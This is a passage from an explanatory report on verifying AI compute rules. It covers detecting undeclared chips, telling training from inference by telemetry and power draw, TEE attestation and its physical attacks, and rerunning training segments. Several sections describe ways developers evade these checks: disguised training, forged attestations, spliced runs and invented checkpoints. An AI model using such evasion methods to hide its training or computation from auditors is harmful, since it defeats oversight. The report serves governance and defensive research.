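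To look for undeclared chips, a regulator needs a total that doesn't depend on the chips' owners, such as the number produced. Suppose factories made a million chips of one type and owners have registered 970,000. The other 30,000 might be in warehouses, scrapped or in a secret data centre. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they could together pass the EU threshold in about ten days. If they were all in one place, a power company would notice their demand of around 40 megawatts, and a satellite might detect their cooling equipment. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over dozens of ordinary-looking sites. This method also requires honest production figures from every manufacturer, and the United States has no easy way to get those from Chinese factories.

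## Can a regulator tell whether a chip is training a model or running one?

A registered chip in the right country can still be doing work that its owner hasn't declared. Compute thresholds apply to training, but a cloud provider's bills show how many chip-hours a customer bought, not whether the customer used them for training. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with workload classification, which uses outside signals such as power draw to infer whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else.

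Classifiers distinguish training from inference well in the laboratory when nobody tries to fool them. In a real data centre, where most jobs break no rules, most of their alarms could be false. Developers also now use so much inference during training that even a correct classification may not give the regulator the information it needs.

### What the chip does differently

During inference, a chip only runs text forward through the model to predict the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes twice as much computation as this forward pass and accounts for four of the six operations in the previous section's formula.

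At the end of each step, the training software updates the weights. This takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read every weight and several other numbers from memory, then write the new values back. Its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, so the chip draws less power.

Suppose an H200, a version of Nvidia's H100 with more and faster memory, trains a model with 4 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens at a time. At the useful speed assumed in the previous section, one step would look roughly like this:

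| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 3.3 × 10^13 operations | 0.08 seconds |
| Backward pass | 6.6 × 10^13 operations | 0.16 seconds |
| Weight update | 110 gigabytes read and written | 0.02 seconds |

The arithmetic in the update would take only about a millisecond if the numbers were already loaded. A power meter would show about a quarter of a second of heavy use and a short dip, and then the pattern would repeat.

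Inference has a different pattern. The chip first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and power use high. It then generates the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each one. Memory speed limits the speed of this second step, so power use falls.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded chips' power use ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs that answered requests. Fine-tuning produced nested cycles, with a deeper drop whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model. When chips answered requests, their power use swung as they alternated between reading and writing, but without those deep drops. However, when requests of similar length started and finished together, power use also rose and fell regularly, so a regular rhythm doesn't prove that a chip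 is training a model.

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows this pattern in measurements of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, whose power use drops together at regular intervals.

### Using the chip's own readings

Nvidia's chips report measurements of their own operation, known as telemetry. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. The readings cover power, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory are, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip. None of them reveals a customer's code, data or weights.

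The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop part to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the recordings into 30-second stretches and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power, how much it varied and whether it repeated. They then used these statistics to build a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to distinguish training from everything else.

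The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen. It detected 98.9% of the training, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Five-second stretches worked almost as well.

The classifier needs to see how the readings change over time, because the intensity of the work alone can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari also measured this intensity, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory and is usually high in training. They tried 286 non-training set-ups, chosen to be difficult cases, and 101 fell inside the training range.

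The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar hardware when it was trained on data from only one type of chip. Versions trained on data from a consumer chip were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. When the training data covered eight types, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. This is encouraging for a regulator facing a new chip, although the training data probably included many of the same programs running on the other eight.

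The experiment was also much simpler than a real data centre. It used only Nvidia chips, and no more than eight in any run. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test a service answering many users at once, though a chatbot company's chips do this much of the time.

### Why most flags could be false

About 62% of the runs in the experiment were training, so most of the classifier's flags were correct. A cloud provider would probably see a very different mix. Suppose it runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, and the classifier gives one verdict per job with the same error rates. The classifier would catch about 99 of the training jobs. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303, so about three quarters of its flags would be false.

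The provider could reduce false flags by requiring a higher score, but it would then miss more training. Watching each job for longer would help if the mistakes were random, since a job wrongly flagged in one stretch would usually pass in the next. But an inference job that resembles training may do so all day.

A second check based on different evidence would be more useful. If it had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first check's, it would clear all but about nine of the 303 wrongly flagged jobs and still flag about 98 of the 99 training jobs. Asking flagged customers for their training logs might provide some of this evidence.

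The regulator can also ignore small customers if it only wants to enforce a high threshold. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP takes almost seven million H100-hours, and few customers buy that much. False flags are therefore easier to manage if the regulator is looking for the largest training runs than if it is trying to find every fine-tuning job.

### Measuring from outside the chip

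Telemetry is most useful when the suspect is a cloud customer, because the provider collects the readings and the customer cannot easily alter them. It is much weaker evidence against the company that operates the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. An operator could send the regulator plausible readings unrelated to what the chip is doing.

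Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the hardware protects the readings from tampering (see "What can a trusted execution environment prove?"). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead took a measurement that the operator's software cannot rewrite. They clamped a current probe around an H200's power cables. The magnetic field around the cables changes with the current, and the probe detects this change. An auditor who owns the probe does not have to trust anything the chip reports.

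The experiment used 930 recordings, each five seconds long, at about ten million readings a second. For each of 17 openly available models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, there were ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings were of idle time and non-AI tasks such as sorting. A classifier labelled recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

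The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The auditor may not need such a fast instrument, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. But she would need physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence at the site.

Both teams also tested disguised training, and found that detection was much lower in the hardest cases but that disguise costs the operator speed.

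The 97% figure comes from a single chip, and all the inference recordings were of a model reading prompts, not writing answers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. One version wrongly flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading stretches. The other, which had also learned from disguised training, wrongly flagged all of them. Kimpson used a different model and recording settings, which may explain part of the failure, but a regulator would face similar differences between sites.

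### Checking the work that the operator declared

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the current while the chip does it, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current stops matching the recordings. The method doesn't identify training, so the monitor needs no examples of training to learn from.

In the experiment, the declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among inference on the test day, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

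That is a good result for one chip, but a large data centre has many thousands. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The false-alarm rate for a busy chip is also very uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. Kimpson used a tiny model with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial service may run many models under constantly changing demand.

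An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor stayed in alarm almost continuously during undeclared but harmless non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions but is not by itself evidence of a violation.

The recordings also have to be complete and contain no training. When they left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice that immediately. Training during the recordings is worse, because the monitor can then treat training as normal without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with work they know to be training.

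A regulator could measure the power supply of a whole building instead of putting a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so their method tracks it. In simulations where no one tried to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

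A 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues show that combining the evidence from successive periods can bring this down to about one false alarm in several hundred days. However, they had no measurements from a real data centre, because companies keep these private, so they built their own model of how inference uses power. Some legitimate inference is also regular enough to set off the detector, such as a large batch of test questions or a group of servers that only read prompts.

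Power draw is better evidence of the type of work than of the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power draw alone sets only a weak limit on how much computation took place.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

All these methods assume that training looks different from inference. This is a poor assumption for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts is inference, and it made up more than half of the extra computation in the previous section's example.

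Writing can take an even larger share of the time, because the model produces one token at a time, which is slow. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which writing took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each training step. In their own tests it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

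*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives a complete set of figures for a smaller project. For its 8-billion-parameter model, generating text took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step of the main reinforcement-learning stage. That stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for the other main training stages combined, so a classifier that missed it would have missed most of the project's training.

During reinforcement learning, a chip generating a model's attempts at a task does much the same work as a chip answering customers. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers use the same inference software for both, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main limit in both cases. If one group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights, a classifier could correctly label most of the chips as running inference, leading the regulator to wrongly conclude that little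 training was taking place. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect it.

The network traffic may still differ. Chips generating attempts for training need updated weights as training proceeds, while a chatbot's chips can keep the same weights until the next release. A regulator that can see the traffic between chips might notice these repeated transfers. Otherwise it would need the developer's records to learn whether the text went to customers or back into training.

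Ansari warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Reinforcement learning is a strong reason to agree, at least for rules that rely on observing individual chips.

### What should a rule count?

Inference also matters after training is finished. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters normally writes a 1,000-token answer, which takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If it instead makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it uses 10,000 times as much computation, but the training total stays the same because the weights haven't changed.

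Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a system that might need 10^26 FLOP of training to do a task in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can use enough inference. With 10^24 FLOP of training, the model would be well below the EU threshold. Ansari compares the European, American and British approaches and finds that none of their thresholds places duties on inference.

Adding all inference to the training total would be a bad solution, because the total would then mostly measure how popular a model was. At 8 × 10^14 FLOP per answer, a chatbot that answered a billion questions a day would use 10^25 FLOP in less than two weeks. A small, harmless model with many users could exceed the threshold, while a powerful model working on a few dangerous problems stayed below it.

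Counting the two uses separately makes more sense. The computation a model uses to write text for its own training should count towards the training total, since that text helps to produce the new weights. For a finished model, the computation spent on a single task is a better guide to what extra inference might achieve. A rule could require a developer to test its model with as much inference as customers are allowed to buy, and to report tasks that use more.

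Some of the necessary records already exist. *Beyond Training* classifies 20 mechanisms for governing inference and rates 15 of them as deployable, based largely on the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business:

| Purpose | Rated deployable | Rated less ready |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Count tokens per request; count reasoning tokens separately; record which region served a request; identify accounts | Classify requests by the parts of the model they use; measure power per request |
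| Verification | Sign the model's requests to other software; report test results; log sources; show the model's reasoning | Have hardware confirm what code ran; prove the computation cryptographically; certify each output |
| Enforcement | Control access; filter output; restrict regions; limit usage; set rules for agents' actions; isolate the software they use; switch a system off | None |

"Deployable" here means that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator can rely on the results. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

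Reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working on a problem before it answers, are the most practical thing on this list for a rule to count, because the big providers already count them for billing. The count would still need to be converted into computation, because a token from a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 20 times as much computation as one from a model with 20 billion. Developers often keep the size of their models secret, which would make the conversion harder. When a model works as an agent, a single task may also involve thousands of separate requests, so the provider would have to add up the tokens from all of them.

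Billing records are no help when someone downloads a model's weights and runs the model on their own chips. They may also be missing when a developer uses its strongest model internally, because there is no customer to bill. Ansari notes that the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties would apply to internal inference. A regulator that wanted to count internal reasoning would have to require developers to keep the same records for their own staff and agents as for paying customers.

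## What can a trusted execution environment prove?

A data-centre operator can forge a chip's telemetry because it controls the software that collects the readings. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates and encrypts a computation to shut the operator out of it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the hardware and the code it has loaded. Cloud companies sell TEEs as "confidential computing" to customers who don't want the companies' staff to see their data. A regulator could use attestations to check which program a developer ran.

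Attestation works on AI chips that developers can already buy, and it slows inference only slightly on a single well-configured server. Its main weakness is to physical attack. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone with access to the inside of a server can defeat some designs, and in AI regulation the developer under investigation may have that access.

### From a built-in key to a signed report

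Attestation relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a file with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how Nvidia uses signatures in its H100 chip. In simplified form, the process has five steps:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret key into every chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
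2. When the chip starts, fixed code in the hardware checks Nvidia's signature on the first layer of the chip's internal software before running it, and each layer then checks the next. The chip also measures the software, which means computing a hash of it. It combines some of these hashes with its built-in secret to make a second key for signing reports, so altered software would leave it with a different key.
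3. The server's main processor encrypts the memory of the protected program, so an operator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. The processor and the AI chip agree on further keys to protect what they send each other.
4. A verifier, such as an auditor, asks for a report and supplies a random number, so that the operator cannot answer with an old report. The chip returns a signed list of its measurements.
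5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's own and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been cancelled. She then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for approved software. A single mismatch means the chip fails.

The AI chip's report covers only Nvidia's software and settings. The program that loads and runs the model starts on the main processor, which has its own TEE, built-in key and report. The processor measures this program as it loads, so a verifier needs both reports. Anyone who can forge the processor's report can also mislead the verifier about what the AI chip did.

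### Testing a model without seeing it

Suppose a rule requires a developer to run an approved test of hacking ability on a new model. The auditor wants proof that the test ran on the real weights, and the developer does not want her to have them. With a TEE, they could proceed like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the file of weights. This is a commitment: it fixes the file without revealing it.
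2. The auditor and the developer both read the test program's source code, build the program and compute its hash. This gives them the measurement to expect.
3. The developer starts the program in a TEE. The program creates a new pair of keys and places the public one in the attestation report.
4. Both sides check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the program can read them, and the auditor does the same with her test questions.
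5. The program hashes the weights, runs the test, and signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the questions and the score.
6. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash of the weights with the one the developer published.

The auditor learns nothing about the model except a score. The developer has to make sure of this in step 2, because a program that printed the weights would produce an equally valid attestation. The auditor can also keep her questions secret, so the developer cannot train the next model on them.

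O'Gara and colleagues list this kind of evaluation among the main uses of hardware-enabled mechanisms. A later section, "How can auditors examine a model without leaking it?", covers how auditors might use it in practice.

### What the signature leaves open

If the hardware is sound, the auditor knows that a genuine chip loaded this program and that the program produced this score for this file of weights, but not whether the program is any good. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) says that a TEE "protects the execution environment, not the program running inside it". If the test program counts an empty answer as a refusal, a model that crashes on every question will get a perfect safety score with a valid signature. The measurement also describes the program as it was at startup, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in the program may leave the measurement unchanged.

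The developer can also supply misleading inputs. The hash shows which file the program tested, but the developer could have fine-tuned a copy of the model to do badly at hacking and committed to that copy. Whether customers get the model the auditor tested is a separate problem (see "Is the model in service the one that was audited?").

An attestation from one chip also cannot rule out activity on another. A developer could test 20 versions of a model and hand over only the most reassuring result. The auditor can prevent this by supplying new questions and accepting only one run for each set. It is much harder to show that the developer did not train a larger model elsewhere, because that requires a complete list of its chips and an account of what each one did.

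Attestation does not always show which machine is at the other end of a connection, either. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied a common way of combining attestation with encrypted internet connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the team tried seven methods of tying the two together, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a connection to a compromised machine after the user had verified a legitimate one. In the example, such an attack could send the auditor's secret questions or the developer's weights to the wrong server.

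### What current hardware offers

CPUs had TEEs before AI chips did. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a server with others. Virtual machines suit AI better because a model needs a lot of supporting software. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware).

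Nvidia added confidential computing to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the fast links between H100s. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. The links matter because large models do not fit on one chip. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has 800 gigabytes of weights, and a Blackwell B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the auditor's test would need at least five B200s.

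In April 2026, Ansari still described the lack of support for several chips as the central limitation of this technology. Measurements on Blackwell have since overtaken that. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with confidential computing on and off:

| Work | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
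| Inference on one chip, adapted software | Less than 1% of speed |
| Inference on one chip, standard software | 34–39% of speed |
| Inference on four chips | About 1.5% of speed |
| Inference on eight chips | About 3% of speed |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training on eight chips, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The arithmetic hardly slows down. The delay comes from communication, because the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the AI chip, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In one test, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of writing text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands together avoids most of this delay, which is partly why the same chip can lose 1% of its speed in some cases and more than 30% in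 others.

Encrypting the links between chips reduces how fast they can exchange data by 10–18%, and better software cannot remove this limit. Training slows down most, because the chips exchange so much data at every step. Inference with short answers also slows down, because the chips exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt. With eight chips, the slowdown was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only 1–4% for answers of 2,048. A multiple-choice safety test would therefore be among the more affected uses, though a 14% slowdown matters little for a test that takes a few hours.

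Training a frontier model in this way would take thousands of chips in many servers, whereas Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, used a single server. Confidential computing currently blocks the direct route between an AI chip's memory and the network, so data has to detour through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this detour slows training. Even a 13% slowdown would add more than three million chip-hours to the 25-million-chip-hour run in the earlier example.

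### Trusting the chip maker

Every step of an attestation depends on the company that made the chip. According to the *AMD SEV-SNP* primer, a user has to believe that AMD built no backdoor into the silicon, keeps its master keys safe, distributes authentic certificates and has left no exploitable flaw in the security processor's software. Nvidia's users depend on Nvidia in much the same way. A dishonest maker, or a thief with its master key, could issue a certificate for a "chip" that exists only as software on a laptop, and the fake chip's reports would pass every check.

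Outsiders have trouble confirming that this trust is justified because most of Nvidia's system is closed. Gu and colleagues had to piece together its design from patents, talks and their own experiments. They found that some bookkeeping data still travelled unencrypted between the processor and the chip, and that about 1,000 of the chip's control settings remained readable from outside without any public explanation. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

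A European regulator checking an American developer may trust Nvidia, which has little to gain from helping one customer cheat. Rival states have more reason to distrust a chipmaker. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on attestations from chips designed by an American company, which the American government might be able to pressure. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese chips. According to Ansari, a state's most dangerous option is to plant a backdoor during design or manufacture, because that would compromise a whole production run, whereas attacking thousands of chips one by one would be impractical.

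A partial remedy is to use a published design for the security processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which both sides could study. They would still have to confirm that the manufactured chips match the design, for example by cutting open a random sample.

### When the owner attacks the machine

TEEs have a long record of security flaws. Ansari calls the history of Intel's SGX cautionary because researchers broke it repeatedly. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX. Makers can fix many of these flaws with updates. A TEE's report identifies the software version, so a verifier can reject a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

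Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device to a server's memory. It worked against current Intel and AMD processors. Because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's TEE, the attack "also breaks GPU attestation", the researchers said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. (A GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

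The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another team went further and made an untrusted virtual machine on an up-to-date Intel system pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief access to the hardware and a device that costs less than $200 to build. The same month, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described how to forge valid AMD attestation reports with software alone, so keeping people away from the hardware is not always enough.

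Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gave the same answer to another report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

This position is reasonable for the product's original market. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and careless administrators, and the cloud company would lose its business if its technicians tampered with machines. Some risk remains. SecurityWeek reports that researchers who developed an earlier physical attack named rogue employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as people who might carry one out.

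A regulator's position is much worse when the developer owns the machine, because the developer has unlimited time with the hardware, full control of the software and a motive to cheat. If the developer could forge the processor's report in the auditor's test, it could pair the hash of the real weights with a score from a test that never took place. The auditor would still see a genuine certificate, the expected measurement and a valid signature.

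Moving the test to someone else's server would help, but the developer would then have to trust that host with its weights, since the host could carry out the same attacks. The two sides could instead share custody of a server by keeping it in a locked room that neither can enter alone. This is feasible for one server running one test, but it would be much harder for a data centre with 100,000 chips, where technicians replace broken parts every day.

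### Hardware built for enforcement

Some researchers want to design chips that store secrets even their owners can't extract. The most ambitious proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a second processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitor all the instructions and data going in and out. It could count the operations in a training run, record hashes of the training data and enforce limits. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the second processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

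With such a complete record, a developer could prove that a chip did not do something, which an ordinary TEE cannot show. The proof would cover only chips with the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss encrypted connections that let chips verify which other chips they are connected to. This could expose a developer that declared a cluster of 1,000 chips but secretly connected another 5,000.

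Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can work, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

Ansari compares FlexHEG with two other ways of counting operations on a chip. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to disable part of it. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that circuits so small could resist a skilled attacker. The other would reuse the chip's existing performance counters. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because engineers built the counters to find bugs. Ansari suggests using the counters for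 domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed enclosures for treaties.

No enclosure will keep out a state with a semiconductor laboratory forever. Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence, the standard that nuclear inspectors apply to their seals. A seal can be breakable as long as inspectors are sure to notice the break at their next visit. For companies and criminals, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying.

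Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, and thinks current techniques can in principle deal with such attacks. The attack with the $200 device makes this look optimistic. Tamper-resistant chips exist. AMD announced some in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but they belong to a line for edge devices (equipment outside data centres) and would not be used to train a frontier model.

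### What is ready to use

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Some mechanisms appear more than once because an easy version is closer to use than a secure one.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative operators; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licences based on developers' reports |
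| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registries | Attestation with commercial TEEs | Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip; controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | Attestation of AI workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
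| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Networking limits built into the chip |

The ratings predate the Blackwell measurements and the September attacks. The measurements show that attesting a test on eight chips is now practical where everyone trusts the host, but the attacks make it look harder than it did in April to attest one on a server that the developer controls. Regulators care most about that use, so "needs research" still seems right for it.

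New hardware will not arrive soon. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get it into wide use. If they started now, it would be in wide use between 2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, and in that case a small group of governments could no longer require the feature everywhere. In the meantime, a regulator that wants to rely on attestation will need inspectors who can visit the server, check its seals and look inside.

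## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer could train its model on one dataset and give a regulator a different, compliant one. Searching that dataset would show what it contains, but not whether the model was trained on it. An attestation could link the dataset to the model, but an auditor has little reason to trust one from a machine that the developer controls.

A verifier can also repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results with the developer's records. This works well if the developer lied about much of its data, but it is likely to miss a small secret addition. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger assurance without exposing trade secrets, but they are still far too slow for large training runs.

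### Rerunning parts of the training

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, or 25 million chip-hours in the earlier example. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes repeating only a sample. In simplified form, the scheme has six steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, code and settings by publishing their hashes.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and reports their hashes. The checkpoints, the settings and the data in the order of use make up the training transcript.
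3. At random moments, built-in software on each chip hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores the result. Inspectors later read these hashes from a random sample of chips.
4. The auditor picks random segments of the transcript, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
5. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the published hashes.
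6. The cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If they differ too much, the segment fails.

The cluster can then run programs that check the transcript against the rules, for example by adding up the FLOPs. The hashes stored on the chips tie the transcript to work that took place. If a chip holds a hash that matches none of the declared transcripts, the developer has to explain it. Shavit's scheme is still a design, with several unsolved problems.

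A developer can use a Merkle tree to commit to a large dataset and later reveal one document at a time. It hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which takes 20 rounds for a million documents. To prove that a document belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals it along with 20 other hashes, and the auditor uses them to recompute the final hash.

### How many segments must the auditor rerun?

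Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments and the developer lied about the data in 1% of them. An auditor who reruns 300 segments at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, because the chance that all 300 are accurate is about 0.99^300, or 5%. The reruns take 3% of the original computation, which is 750,000 chip-hours in the example.

Her chances fall quickly if the developer lied about fewer segments:

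| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 reruns catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single false segment, she would have to rerun 9,500 segments, almost the whole training run. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, even a single segment would cover 1.5 billion, enough for more than 10,000 novels.

### Faking a transcript

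Shavit took the idea of rerunning training segments from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a scheme for proving who owns a model. The scheme assumes that a thief who steals the finished weights doesn't have the training transcript and will spend less on faking one than the original training cost. That assumption may not hold for a regulator, because a developer with something to hide knows the true transcript and may be willing to pay for a second training run to cover up the first.

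Researchers soon found ways to fake transcripts even under the easier assumption. An attacker can join the start of an innocent run to the end of a secret one, which leaves only one false segment. He can invent checkpoints between the two runs so that no sudden jump in the weights reveals the splice. He can also choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or craft training examples that push the weights in the direction he wants. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that nobody yet knew how to make the scheme provably robust.

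*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces defences against all of these attacks. To stop the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or data, its method calculates both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in one document would produce a completely different order. The developer therefore doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given example, and can't tailor the example to them.

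They also found a test for invented checkpoints. Just after a model trains on a segment, its loss on that segment is unusually low compared with its loss on similar text it has not trained on, and the effect then fades. The auditor can measure this on just 1% of the declared data and check whether the effect is strongest at the checkpoint saved right after the model supposedly trained on each segment. This is a kind of membership inference, but it is much easier for the auditor than for the novelist in the earlier section, because the auditor can compare checkpoints from before and after the model trained on the text. The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any reruns.

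In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the test exposed glued runs and invented checkpoints. It could also show that the developer had skipped some of the declared data. But it did not detect added data, because the auditor cannot test for documents she doesn't know about. Rerunning a segment reveals the addition if she picks the right one. A large addition may move the weights unusually far, which would help her choose the segment, but a developer can mask this by leaving out some of the declared data.

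Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They say it therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). The method can support a developer's claim to have trained mainly on the declared dataset, but not a claim to have used nothing else.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

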